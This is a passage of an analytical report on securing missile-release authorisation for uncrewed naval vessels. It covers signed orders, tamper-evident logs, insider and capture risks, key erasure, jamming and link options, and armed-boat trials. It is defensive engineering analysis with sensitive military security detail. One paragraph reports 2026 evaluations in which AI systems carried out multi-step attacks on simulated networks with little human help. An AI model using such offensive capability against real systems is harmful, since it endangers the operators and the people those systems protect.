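Separation also keeps the release check small enough to examine properly. Where software can remove a safety feature, *MIL-STD-1901A* requires detailed analysis and testing to show that no credible software or hardware failure can compromise the protection. A team can do that for a few thousand lines of code that compare signatures, times and positions. If the check were part of the millions of lines that navigate a ship through traffic, the team could hardly examine them all to that standard, and it would have to start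 again after every change.

The release check should keep its keys in a chip that uses them internally and never outputs them. If orders carry tags made with a shared secret, the chip has to keep that secret from anyone who opens the cabinet. If orders carry digital signatures, an intruder who replaces the checking key with their own can sign orders that the vessel will accept, so the chip must refuse a new key unless the proper authority has signed it.

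Software updates need signatures too, and the vessel should verify its software each time it starts. Signatures alone would still let someone reinstall an old, genuine version with a known flaw, so the release check should also keep a version number that can only go up.

The log needs similar protection. Each entry can contain a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. An intruder who controls the recorder could still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end. If the vessel regularly sends the latest fingerprint ashore, investigators can detect changes to anything logged before the last transmission. The vessel should log refusals as well as launches, because a run of refused orders may be the first sign of an attack.

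### Suppliers, technicians and updates

All these protections depend on the people who build and maintain the vessel, who never use the control link. A supplier could deliver a relay controller with a hidden fault, or a dishonest technician could wire around the relay. If the vessel had two interlocks from different suppliers, an attacker would have to corrupt both, though the navy would have to test and stock two products. After every repair, staff can also send the finished vessel orders they know to be false and measure whether current reaches a dummy igniter.

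Maintenance gives a dishonest technician a chance to tamper with the vessel. In an example from the Department of Defense, technicians work on a system with its tamper detection switched off so that their work does not accidentally release a weapon. This protects the technicians, but it also means that the vessel will not detect tampering. A better arrangement is to remove a physical link from the firing circuit before work begins and have a second person inspect the work before the link is refitted.

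Insiders are harder to stop because some of them have to be trusted with the release check. The person who writes an update should not be able to sign it alone, and the person who signs it should not control the log. Separating these roles stops a single disgruntled employee from changing the release check on every vessel at once, but it fails if two people conspire or one coerces the other.

Updates matter more when vessels share software. In *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems*, Stefany, Kilby and Smith (2021) told Congress of a plan for common standards and a laboratory that would build a library of certified, reusable code for uncrewed craft. New software would be checked for security and autonomous performance. The Navy could then correct a flaw once for many vessels, but a flaw that the laboratory missed would spread just as widely.

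Reused code can fail even when nobody has tampered with it. In its guide, the Department of Defense cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996. A module carried over from Ariane 4, though not needed in flight, tried to store a number in too small a space, and the flight computer then steered by an error message. The guide also gives an example of a drone that stops verifying all its incoming messages when someone removes its remote-control function. After any update, testers therefore need to check the whole path from receiver to firing circuit, including parts that nobody meant to change.

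Evaluations of AI systems' cyber skills in 2026 are another reason to keep the release check small. The strongest systems could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks with little human help, so defenders should expect attackers to find flaws in ordinary software sooner and be ready to fix them faster. The evaluators did not test ships, and success against an office network would not show that an AI system could close a relay that isn't wired to the network.

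### What a captor could learn

An enemy that captures a vessel has unlimited time to study its equipment. It could copy the software and search for flaws, read the format of the vessel's orders, recover old target data and examine the missiles. The Department of Defense's reasons to design for safe recovery include protecting sensitive information and preventing reuse by unauthorised people. NDIA's *Unmanned System Safety Guide*, a 2018 slide set, lists losing a system to the enemy as a safety concern alongside accidental firing.

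The worst thing an enemy could discover would be a shared secret that also works on other vessels. Giving each vessel its own secret limits the damage to that vessel, but gives the authoriser's equipment more keys to manage. Digital signatures avoid this problem, but each order must still name its vessel and missile, as the guide recommends. Otherwise, an enemy could copy an order meant for one vessel and send it to another.

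The vessel also holds keys for reading encrypted traffic. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, warn that an enemy who captured an uncrewed vessel could penetrate fleet networks and threaten several ships. A vessel can limit the damage by using a one-way function each day to calculate a new key from the old one, then deleting the old one. The captor could not read traffic recorded on earlier days but could still calculate the next day's key, so the fleet has to issue unrelated keys as soon as it knows the vessel is lost.

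Erasing the keys before a captor reaches them would protect them, but a false alarm would disarm the vessel. The trigger might be an order from the authoriser, a sensor on the cabinet door, or a long loss of contact while the vessel is outside its planned area. Suppose a door sensor gives one false alarm in 1,000 days. Thirty vessels on 30-day patrols spend a total of 900 days at sea, so false alarms would disarm almost one vessel a month on average. An enemy might also learn to set off the sensor deliberately. Requiring two different signs of intrusion would reduce false alarms, but a careful captor might then prevent the erasure by avoiding just one of them.

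Erasure also needs stored power, because a boarding party may cut the supply first. With enough time and skill, someone who has possession of the vessel could remove a missile and build new firing equipment for it. The release check can only delay this, so preventing it requires an escort, a recovery team or a way of disabling the weapon.

According to Panter and Falcone, an uncrewed vessel has to stay far enough from crewed ships that its radio signals do not reveal them, but close enough for those ships to repair, recover or sink it. In the working case, a missile vessel would be 20 kilometres from its escort. The escort would need about 26 minutes to reach it at 25 knots, so for at least that long the vessel would have to protect its keys or erase them without help.

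### What naval researchers have tried

In 2024 the Navy tested a security method called *zero trust* on uncrewed vessels during Trident Warrior, its annual experiment at sea. Under zero trust, every person, sensor and data feed has to prove its identity at each request, even inside the network. On a missile vessel, this would make it harder for an intruder in the engine-monitoring system to reach the mission computer.

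Leister (2024), in *The U.S. Navy's Cybersecurity Program Office (PMW 130) Leads the Charge*, reports that the Navy's cybersecurity office and the Naval Postgraduate School took part in the trial with an uncrewed-vessel squadron, Microsoft and Dell. Scott Jasper, the principal investigator, said the achievement was important because it showed that the chosen defences were viable. Leister does not describe any attacks on the system, mention a weapon release, or give detection rates or the delay the checks added to orders. The trial is therefore evidence that a team could run zero trust on a vessel at sea, but it gives a designer little evidence about whether a capable attacker could get past it.

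Jasper has also led a project on defending large uncrewed vessels against advanced adversaries. His summary, *LUSV Cyber Defense*, describes a plan to install new technology and test whether it can detect and defeat attacks, but includes no results. Even if the test succeeded, the vessel would still need the release check, because zero trust controls who may send requests within the network, and the release check has to work even after an attacker has bypassed that control.

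Another group at the school addressed the problem of orders that are genuine but wrong. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) wrote mission orders in a form that people can understand and software can read. A program tests the orders for contradictions, and the team then assesses them in simulation. They applied the method to four scenarios: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates, and responding to a hospital ship that gives off a warship's electronic signals.

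In the hospital-ship case, an enemy has planted the signals to provoke an attack. A vessel that reacts at once sends a robot swarm against friendly or neutral shipping, which the researchers class as a war crime. In their second version, the orders forbid an automatic counterattack, and a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. This restores a little of what a crew could do, since a rule can now catch an order or sensor report that contradicts the mission, provided somebody anticipated the contradiction.

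Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can keep control over long distances, even with poor or deceptive communications, by using well-defined orders and secure data. They sign and encrypt messages, and suggest that a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, could reveal missing messages. Four scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The missile maker Raytheon also funded the work and employed Wu. The researchers recommend further tests with real hardware and a formal qualification process for uncrewed systems.

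On the missile vessel, a program of this kind would fit best in the authoriser's equipment and the mission computer, where it could warn of a bad order or stop it from being forwarded. It should never be able to approve an order. Putting it inside the release check would add a large body of software to the part that most needs to stay simple.

### Thirty days with nobody aboard

An uncrewed vessel can lose the ability to fire without being attacked. Panter and Falcone, who have both served as US Navy surface warfare officers, argue that attention to hacking has obscured this simpler problem. The computers that monitor the engines, generators and cooling pumps also depend on those machines for electricity and cooling. A clogged seawater intake can overheat a network cabinet and make the network fail, so that the next fault goes undetected. On a crewed ship, a sailor might hear a strange noise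 from the pump or push a loose circuit card back into place.

One example is the Mayflower, a research ship with no crew that crossed the Atlantic in 2022. Its sensors and software worked well, but a broken metal coupling on the generator ended its first attempt, and it had an electrical fault during the successful crossing. A team ashore spotted both problems through constant communication, which a missile vessel could not maintain while trying to stay hidden.

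Military radios use cryptographic keys that expire, and they may also need replacing after a power interruption. If a new key fails its check, an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to reload it by hand. A vessel with working missiles but a failed key loader will reject every order, and the authoriser may not know why.

Stefany and colleagues had told Congress a year earlier that the Navy was setting up a site ashore to test whether engines and electrical systems would stay reliable over long periods. Panter and Falcone accept that sending keys by radio is workable and that automatic key changes are in development, but they expect some drawbacks of an empty ship to remain despite well-funded testing. Their case looks strongest for faults caused by conditions that testers ashore rarely reproduce, such as salt, weed and weeks of rough water. For its 2026 order, the Navy required vessels to complete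 a run of roughly 26 hours, which is less than 4 per cent of a 30-day patrol. Designers can reduce the risk to the release check with a separate battery and a stored spare key, but neither would help if the launcher had failed.

Britain's search for a missile silo that can go 30 days unattended shows the difficulty. In its request of 27 May, the ministry calls this state "prepared for firing" and asks for silos that fit the CAMM and Aster families of air-defence missiles, according to Defence Blog's *Britain seeks missile launchers for its crewless warship fleet* (2026). In an update on 30 June, the ministry acknowledged that present and planned silos need "high levels of maintenance and operator interaction", according to Naval Technology. The Mk 41 launcher, which Britain is fitting to new frigates, is thought to need about half an hour of checks a day, or about 15 hours over 30 days, and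 an uncrewed vessel would have nobody aboard to do them. A US Navy maintenance note from 2021 also reported growing numbers of hatch failures on ships with the Mk 41 and attributed them to seawater getting in.

The American advice is to load and energise weapons as late as possible. A vessel that must stay prepared for a month has to carry its missiles from the start, but its firing circuit need not have power. "Prepared" should mean that the missile is healthy and the release check is running, with both relays open and the power isolated. The launcher can then energise the circuit within the one minute the working requirement allows.

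The authoriser also has to know that the relays still work. The vessel can test them one at a time, with the other open and the power isolated, so that no test can complete the firing circuit. A sensor should confirm that the hatch has opened before the missile ignites, because igniting it under a jammed hatch could wreck the vessel. Reporting the results by radio might let an enemy locate the vessel, so it may have to save routine results and transmit only faults.

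The ministry has also asked about replacing a whole module of empty cells at once, perhaps in a shipping container. If the release check is inside the module, its keys and its record of used authorisations leave the vessel with it, and dockside staff have to protect both. If the release check stays on the vessel, each new module must be shown to contain no other path to the igniters. The ministry also aims for sea and land launchers to share 90 per cent of their components. This would make spare parts easier to find, but one hidden flaw could then affect launchers on ships, lorries and shore bases.

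## Local control within line of sight

Line-of-sight control is the most direct of the three means, because a nearby ship, aircraft or shore post sends the order straight to the vessel by radio, laser or cable.

### Radio, laser and cable

An ordinary ship's radio transmits in every direction, while a directional antenna concentrates the signal on the uncrewed vessel and has to stay pointed at it as both craft roll. A beam ten degrees wide is 3.5 kilometres across at a distance of 20 kilometres. A receiver outside the beam picks up far less of the signal, though every antenna leaks some sideways.

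A laser beam is much narrower. One that widens by a metre per kilometre is 20 metres across at the same distance, so an eavesdropper would have to be almost alongside the vessel. But the equipment must aim very precisely, and fog scatters the light.

The best public evidence on laser communication at sea comes from a 2017 Navy exercise off San Diego. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Demonstrates High-Bandwidth Communications Capability at Sea* reports that the laboratory's engineers linked a ship to the shore and sent error-free data over more than 25 kilometres, voice over more than 35, and chat messages over 45, the limit of the line of sight. An authorisation is about as short as a chat message. The engineers then put a terminal on Sea Hunter, an uncrewed prototype that had people aboard for the test, and held a link to another ship over more than 10 kilometres while both ships rolled. They also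 established links of more than 10 kilometres in fog that at times cut visibility to two or three kilometres.

These are good results, but the laboratory was describing its own product and does not report a 20-kilometre link between two moving ships, which the working case needs. The Navy is still studying how fog, rain and turbulence disturb the beam. DVIDS's *NIWC Atlantic Advances Naval Communication with New Laser Ranges* describes test ranges, opened in spring 2025, where researchers do this work.

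The third option is an optical fibre, which unwinds from a spool as the craft moves away. It gives off no radio signal to detect and cannot be jammed, but it can break.

### How far the link reaches

The earth's curvature limits radio and laser links. For radio, the greatest distance in kilometres is about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere normally bends radio waves slightly downwards. Two 20-metre masts give 4.12 × (4.47 + 4.47), or about 37 kilometres. Light bends less, so a laser's reach is a few kilometres shorter.

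| Controller's antenna | Height | Reach to a vessel with a 20 m mast | Reach to a vessel with a 5 m mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small boat | 3 m | 26 km | 16 km |
| Warship | 20 m | 37 km | 28 km |
| Clifftop post | 100 m | 60 km | 50 km |
| Helicopter | 300 m | 90 km | 81 km |
| Aircraft | 3,000 m | 244 km | 235 km |

The formula gives the longest clear path but does not show whether the signal will be strong enough at that distance. It also helps to judge advertised ranges. Breaking Defense (2017) cites a Navy document that gives a laser system called TALON a range of up to 70 kilometres. Two ships that far apart would each need a mast more than 70 metres high, so the figure makes more sense for a hilltop or an aircraft.

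In the working case, the crewed ship is 20 kilometres from the missile vessel, well inside the 37-kilometre limit. If the two moved apart at 15 knots, they would lose the link after about 37 minutes. The headquarters, 3,000 kilometres away, is far beyond that range.

An aircraft at 3,000 metres can relay orders between a ship and a vessel up to 488 kilometres apart if it stays midway between them. If it flies above the missile vessel instead, it has a line of sight to the target 150 kilometres away and could supply the target's position as well as relay the order. At 1,000 metres, its line of sight would end just short of the target. The US Navy tried part of this arrangement in 2017, when an uncrewed boat received target data from an uncrewed aircraft for the first time, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command.

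The target's radar can also detect the relay aircraft, and the aircraft has to land between flights. If each flight provides four hours on station, continuous cover for a 30-day patrol takes 180 flights. A navy would probably launch a relay only when it expected to fire.

### What the authoriser can see

From 20 kilometres away, the authoriser's own radar shows where the missile vessel is. If the vessel reports a different position, someone may be spoofing its satellite navigation. The radar may also show a boat approaching the missile vessel, and the authoriser's crew can confirm that a missile has launched. An authoriser ashore would have to rely on the vessel's reports for much of this.

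Local control gives the authoriser a better view of the launcher but not of the target. The target is between 130 and 170 kilometres from the crewed ship, far below the horizon, so the authoriser relies on the same tracking aircraft or ship as someone in the distant headquarters. At a range of a few kilometres, the uncrewed vessel's own cameras can show both the target and anything near it, and the trials so far have mostly concerned fighting at that range.

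### Trials with armed boats

On 24 October 2012 the US Navy fired six Israeli-designed Spike missiles from an 11-metre uncrewed boat. According to the Navy's account in Unmanned Systems Technology, people in a control centre ashore steered the boat, found targets with its sensors and fired the missiles, hitting both stationary and moving ones up to 3.5 kilometres away. Each missile trailed a thin optical fibre that let the operator update its aim and check until impact that it was following the right target.

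The firings showed that people ashore could carry out the whole sequence and keep some control after release. That later control depended on the missile's fibre, and the anti-ship missiles in the working case have no equivalent. The Navy's account does not give the distance from the control centre to the boat or mention any attempt to jam or deceive the link.

The next American project put a heavy machine gun and a Hellfire missile launcher on a 12-metre boat. When the Navy showed the concept to visitors in March 2018, the weapons stood on a pier and live firings were still being planned, according to NAVSEA's *'Realm of the Possible' Revealed by Multi-Mission Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2018). Kevin Green, one of the engineers, said the team wanted to automate every step leading to a launch and depend little on "what is usually an unreliable datalink".

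By July 2019 the boat, now called the Expeditionary Warfare USV, was taking part in a Marine Corps exercise in North Carolina. *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (NAVSEA, 2019) reports that it searched for possible threats by itself while its operators decided whether to engage them. The operators could work from a ship or from the shore. NAVSEA mentions neither a live firing nor the control distance, so the exercise is evidence of how people and software can divide the work, but offers little evidence of whether an authorisation would arrive under attack. Green's remark also points to a risk, because engineers who expect the link to fail have a reason to move decisions onto the boat, and these could include the approval to fire.

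At a London arms fair in 2019, BAE Systems connected a 7.8-metre Pacific 24 boat to the combat system of the British frigate HMS Argyll (BAE Systems, 2019). The company said that a trained operator would always make the final decision on targeting and engagement with the planned weapon. In a test off Plymouth in October 2021, Argyll controlled the boat from up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) away, according to the Royal Navy (2021). Commands from the ship directed the boat to carry out simple missions, identify targets and point its camera and weapon station at them.

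The trial showed that operators in the operations room of a frigate under way could control a small boat, at slightly less than the distance in the working case. Sailors were aboard the boat for safety, and the Royal Navy does not report that any shots were fired. If the frigate's antenna was 25 metres above the water and the boat's was 3 metres, the radio horizon would have been about 28 kilometres away, so something other than the earth's curvature may have set the 10-mile limit.

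### Why a short link is harder to attack

Over a local link, the order passes from the authoriser's terminal to the ship's radio and then to the vessel, with no satellite operator or distant network that could fail, leak information or let an intruder in. Kyle Cregge, a US Navy officer, wants every crewed ship to sail with its own group of missile vessels. He argues in *Every Ship a SAG and the LUSV Imperative* that having a commander on the scene simplifies the communications that human control of weapons requires.

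A short link is also harder to jam. Radio signals in open space weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 200 kilometres from the vessel needs 100 times the power of the escort's transmitter 20 kilometres away for its signal to arrive equally strong. If the vessel's antenna points at the escort and weakens signals from other directions by a factor of 100, the jammer needs 10,000 times the power.

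The signal takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second to cover 20 kilometres. This short delay matters for steering a boat by camera, but much less for a launch with a one-minute allowance. Within that minute, the authoriser's equipment can resend the same authorisation many times. Even if each attempt has only a 30% chance of arriving, at least one of nine independent attempts gets through about 96% of the time, and the release check discards any extra copies. Under continuous jamming, the attempts are not independent, and all nine may fail together.

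Attackers usually have to come within radio range, but they can still be far away. A boat with a 20-metre mast has to be within 37 kilometres of the missile vessel to have a clear radio path, while an aircraft at 10,000 metres can be 430 kilometres away.

### Can a local link be hacked?

Whether a link with no connection to the internet can be hacked depends on where the attacker starts.

Someone on another continent has no direct path to the uncrewed vessel if the vessel's only receiver is the local one and the ship's control terminal is connected to nothing else. Both conditions are hard to maintain. The vessel will probably have other receivers for navigation and maintenance, and crews want the control terminal connected to the ship's other systems. In the 2021 trial, Argyll's team had a temporary control centre in the hangar but also built the controls into the operations room. Connecting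 the controls to the ship's systems makes the boat more useful to the ship, but it can give an intruder in the ship's network a route to the boat.

Panter argues in *Unmanned Ships* that people should assume any uncrewed craft with outside communications is vulnerable to cyberattack. One of his examples is the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code reached customers through a trusted supplier's normal updates. A short radio range would not protect against this kind of attack.

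The release check stops forged and replayed orders from an attacker within radio range, but it does not stop jamming. The vessel's radio also has to process a signal before anything can verify it, so a flaw in the radio's software could let a specially made signal take over the communications computer. The attacker still could not fire a missile, but could block every genuine order.

The most dangerous attacker is already on the controlling ship, in person or through its software. An order signed there with the real key passes the vessel's authentication checks, and a better link only delivers it more reliably. For example, malicious software might show the authoriser a frigate's position but submit a ferry's position for signature.

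A small, separate signing device would prevent software elsewhere on the ship from changing what the authoriser signs without being noticed. The device would hold the key, show the target's position and the missile's number on its own screen, and sign only after the authoriser had checked them and pressed a button. The software could still supply a false radar picture, leading the authoriser to approve the wrong position. The only remedy for that is to compare the position with an independent source.

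A local link is therefore well protected against a distant attacker, provided the navy actually isolates both ends. It is less well protected against a nearby attacker, and it has no protection against one who controls the authorising ship.

### What it costs the controlling ship

Every radio transmission can help an enemy find the sender. An authorisation of 500 bytes takes only 0.04 seconds to send at 100 kilobits a second, and a directional antenna makes it harder to intercept. Live video from the vessel is much more exposed because it runs continuously, so the authoriser may have to choose between good video and staying hidden. Lasers lower the risk of detection, as the Navy scientist John Wells explains in DVIDS's *Sending Messages on Laser Beams*, and so ease that choice when the weather allows.

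An enemy who finds the vessel and knows that a ship controls it directly can also limit the search for that ship to within 37 kilometres of the vessel. That circle covers about 4,300 square kilometres, a small area for a patrol aircraft with a good radar.

The crewed ship is also close to the fighting. If the target's missiles reach as far as the vessel's own, they may reach a controller 130 kilometres away. This risk to the crew undermines one of the main reasons for taking people off the missile ship. Panter expects the risk to grow during a war. If satellites fail, ships and aircraft have to relay the orders. As the cheaper uncrewed relays are lost, crewed ships may have to move closer to the enemy to replace them.

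Cregge regards a nearby crewed ship as an advantage because it can repair the uncrewed vessel and stop others from seizing it. His argument is strong for the weeks of a patrol when nobody fires, but weaker during a battle. He also allows for occasional missions well over the horizon, for which the uncrewed vessel would need a relay or another link.

Fighting in Ukraine shows that controllers quickly become targets. Ukrainian military sources reported in early 2026 that Russian forces were hunting drone operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater wide battlefield air interdiction campaign*. A warship can defend itself better than a drone team can, but it is a much more valuable target.

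If one ship controls four vessels with 16 missiles each, an enemy who sinks it or wrecks its antennas prevents the launch of 64 missiles. A second ship carrying someone entitled to authorise release reduces that risk, provided the vessels already hold the key that verifies its signatures. Two ships close together may still be lost in the same attack.

### Fibre-optic control in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces now use optical fibre on a large scale, mostly to control small attack drones that carry a camera and crash into their target. According to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, the risk that someone intercepts the control signals is "virtually nonexistent", and the clearer pictures help operators tell real vehicles from inflatable decoys. Clearer pictures would also help an authoriser tell real targets from decoys.

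The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. In May 2025 the commander of a Ukrainian drone battalion said that his unit had used them effectively at up to 15 kilometres and that Russian ones reached 30. By January 2026 most Ukrainian units worked at 15 to 25 kilometres and a few were trying 40 to 50, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone operator said that Russian forces were already using 50-kilometre spools, as Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) reports.

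Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, also reports that fibre drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. Rising fibre prices may slow this growth. According to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, and some manufacturers are turning back to wireless control.

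Many fibre drones still fail. The battalion commander interviewed in *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025) estimated that a working fibre drone has about a 50% or higher chance of reaching its target, while for radio drones the chance could fall to 30%. These are one commander's estimates, and fewer than 5% of his drones used fibre at the time. The estimates also reflect failures unrelated to the link, such as those caused by pilot error or enemy fire. But he said that mishandling could tear the fibre, and soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda about faulty spools and whole deliveries of defective drones.

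Other drones can also cut the fibre as they cross it. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that most systems therefore add a backup radio. On a missile vessel, an attacker could cut the fibre to force the authoriser onto the radio, which the attacker can jam. The backup would need the same authentication as the fibre, and the authoriser would need to know which link was in use.

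Russia has tried controlling boats through fibre-optic cable. In one 2025 design, the cable sinks to the seabed, according to Mezha's *Russia has developed an unmanned combat boat using fiber optics*. Russian sources claimed in early 2026 that another boat, Skorlupa, was in mass production. Ukraine's navy spokesman said in NV's *Russia tests fiber-optic naval drone designed to carry FPV drones* that the navy had no confirmed case of Skorlupa being used.

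These craft make short trips, often one-way. A missile vessel patrolling at 10 knots would use up a 50-kilometre spool in 2.7 hours, and would travel more than 13,000 kilometres in 30 days. It could use the cable only in the hour before a launch, but someone would have to connect the two ships whatever the sea conditions, and both would have to keep their propellers clear of the cable. Fibre would be more practical for a vessel moored off a defended coast, where the cable could stay on the seabed and the authoriser could work from a building ashore.

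## Control over long-range datalinks

The headquarters in the working case is 3,000 kilometres from the missile vessel. Its orders have to travel by satellite, relay aircraft or high-frequency radio, often through equipment the navy does not own.

### The path of an order

A launch order that goes by satellite passes through seven stages, and something can go wrong at each of them.

| Stage | What happens there | What an enemy, a fault or the owner can do |
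|---|---|---|
| Authoriser's terminal | The authoriser checks and signs the order | Malicious software can show one target and submit another for signature |
| Shore network | Cables carry the order to a ground station | A cut cable blocks the order, congestion delays it, and an intruder can copy, hold or alter it |
| Ground station | A large dish transmits the order | A power cut blocks it, and an intruder can copy, hold or alter it |
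| Radio path up | The order travels to the satellite | A jammer inside the satellite's receiving area can block it |
| Satellite | The satellite retransmits the order, sometimes through other satellites | A fault or the owner's decision can block or delay it |
| Radio path down | The order reaches the vessel and a wide area around it | A jammer near the vessel can block it, and anyone in the area with a suitable receiver can record it |
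| Vessel's modem | The modem turns the signal into data for the vessel's computers | A bad update can disable the modem, and an intruder can hold or alter the order |

Between the authoriser's device and the release check, the signature, encryption and two-minute limit protect the order against alteration, reading and delay. An eavesdropper can still notice a burst of messages before a launch, so the headquarters may need to send dummy messages at a steady rate. These measures cannot get a blocked order through, so an attack between the device and the release check will usually prevent a release. To cause a false release, an attacker has to compromise the device or the release check itself.

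The vessel's report returns by the same route and needs the same protection. If an enemy could forge a report that the missile had failed to launch, the authoriser might approve a second launch against a target already under attack. If no report arrives, the authoriser cannot tell whether the authorisation or the report was lost. The safe response is to resend the original authorisation, which can enable at most one launch, because a new authorisation could launch a second missile.

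### Satellites, relay aircraft and high-frequency radio

A *geostationary* satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator and matches the earth's rotation, so it stays at one point in the sky. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down. Low-orbit satellites fly at a few hundred kilometres and cross the sky in minutes, so a service needs hundreds or thousands of them for continuous coverage. High-frequency radio, at 3 to 30 megahertz, needs no relay because a layer of the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to earth beyond the horizon.

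| Link | Travel time over 3,000 km, one way | Rough capacity for one vessel | Resistance to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite | 0.25 s | Up to tens of megabits a second | Varies widely. The satellite's position is known and its signal is faint |
| Low-orbit satellites | About 0.02 s | Tens of megabits a second or more | Better, because the satellites are many, close and moving |
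| Chain of relay aircraft | About 0.01 s | Megabits a second | Good with directional antennas, but the enemy can shoot down the aircraft |
| High-frequency radio | About 0.01 s | 75 bits to 10 kilobits a second in an ordinary channel | Varies by the hour, and a jammer can also reach past the horizon |

These times cover only the signal's travel through space or air. Equipment adds further delay, which can reach seconds on a slow radio.

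A geostationary satellite's distance makes its link easier to jam. A jamming aircraft 200 kilometres from the vessel needs only about one 32,000th of the satellite's power to match its signal strength there. A dish pointed at the satellite offsets much of that difference by filtering out signals from the side. A jammer can also target the satellite itself, which stays at a fixed point in the sky, and disrupt many users at once. Jamming low-orbit satellites requires tracking several of them across the sky. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, claimed in October 2026 that its Starlink network was the only system in Ukraine that nobody could jam or blow up, "at least for now", according to enikos.gr's *Μασκ κατά Ουκρανίας* (2026). Musk has a commercial interest in the claim, but Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink for long-range attack drones partly because it resists jamming.

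Aircraft are an expensive way to relay a control link over 3,000 kilometres. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres have radio line of sight to each other up to 824 kilometres apart, and each can reach a 20-metre mast at 430 kilometres. The working case would therefore need four aircraft in a line, and losing any one would break the chain. It would be more practical to fly one aircraft near the vessel and give it its own satellite link, with the dish above the clouds and farther from jammers on the surface.

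High-frequency radio is attractive because it would still work if an enemy destroyed every satellite. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Innovations* proposes high-frequency sets that adapt to conditions, with directional antennas, for a lightly crewed warship operating where an enemy disrupts communications. However, that ship would have 28 people aboard who could keep a difficult radio working, while an uncrewed missile vessel would have nobody to do so.

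### What a release needs from the link

In the working case, the order itself needs very little capacity. The table compares a slow high-frequency channel with a satellite service in the L band, a range of radio frequencies that rain hardly affects. Inmarsat Government's sales page, *Unmanned Surface Vessels (USV)*, lists speeds from an uncrewed vessel of up to 3.8 megabits a second in the L band, 12 in the commercial Ka band and 90 in the military Ka band.

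| Message | Data | High-frequency radio at 2.4 kb/s | L-band satellite at 3.8 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | 500 bytes | 1.7 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Still picture | 200 kilobytes | 11 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| One minute of video | 15 megabytes | 14 hours | 32 seconds |

The picture sent by high-frequency radio would arrive six minutes after the target's position had expired under the five-minute limit. The authoriser could still view the picture, but the release check would reject any order based on that position.

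A missile vessel can usually operate with short orders and short reports. It rarely has useful pictures to send, because its target is 150 kilometres away and the aircraft tracking the target can send pictures straight to the headquarters over its own link. Uncrewed boats that manoeuvre close to other ships do need video, because a controller has to see what is around them. The Royal Navy (2025) reports that five small Rattler boats sent camera and sensor data back to the trials ship Patrick Blackett while escorting ships in a British demonstration.

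The sender can also make a short order much harder to jam by spreading the signal over a far wider band than it needs, in a pattern that only the sender and receiver know. The receiver's advantage over a jammer grows roughly with the ratio of bandwidth to data rate. In a 10-megahertz band, video at two megabits a second gains a factor of five, while an order at 400 bits a second gains a factor of 25,000. The order takes ten seconds to send at that rate, which leaves time for five or six attempts within the minute that the requirement allows. This is a strong reason to give the release order its own slow channel.

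The quarter-second delay matters little, because a warship at 30 knots moves less than four metres in that time and nobody has to steer the missile vessel by camera.

### Firings with the operator ashore

The nearest public precedents are two American exercises in 2023. On 23 October, a T38 Devil Ray, a fast uncrewed boat, launched small munitions at a target boat in waters off the Arabian Peninsula and hit it directly each time, according to NAVCENT's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023). A person ashore in the Robotics Operations Center of the US Navy's Task Force 59 made the engagement decisions.

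The weapons were loitering munitions, which can circle before they attack. Binnie's *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions* describes a Navy video in which a munition's camera feed guides it to a stationary floating target. Somebody could therefore probably still have intervened after launch, which would not be possible with the missiles in the working case.

The Navy repeated the exercise on 27 November with a crewed ship, USS Indianapolis, as staging base and command centre. *Littoral Combat Ship, Unmanned Systems Pair Up to Advance Lethality* (Vernier, 2023) reports that the ship, three uncrewed boats and an uncrewed aircraft shared target data over a *mesh network*, in which each member can relay messages for the others. The person ashore again made the decisions, although sailors were much closer.

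Neither account specifies the distance between the operator and the boat, or whether the order went by satellite, relay or a string of ordinary radios. They also omit how long an order took, whether each munition needed a separate one, and whether anyone tried to jam the link. The exercises are good evidence that a person ashore can direct a firing when nobody interferes, but they provide no basis for estimating how many orders would arrive in a war.

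Even less is public about the crewless sailboat that launched two missiles during the RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii in 2026. Lockheed Martin (2026) made the missiles, which have a much shorter range than those in the working case, and Saildrone (2026) built the 20-metre vessel. Both companies say that the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System (ARES), "a remotely operated combat system", enabled the launch, and that the vessel acted on target data for a craft standing in for a fast boat. They do not say who authorised the launch or where that person was, though ARES sounds like equipment that would carry an authorisation. They also omit the type of link, the distance and whether the missiles hit. The companies worked with the carrier group of USS Theodore Roosevelt, so the controller may have been on a ship within sight.

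Saildrone next plans to put the Mk 70 launcher on its 52-metre Spectre. That step will matter more to a missile fleet, and it will be harder to report on without mentioning the authorisation of weapon release.

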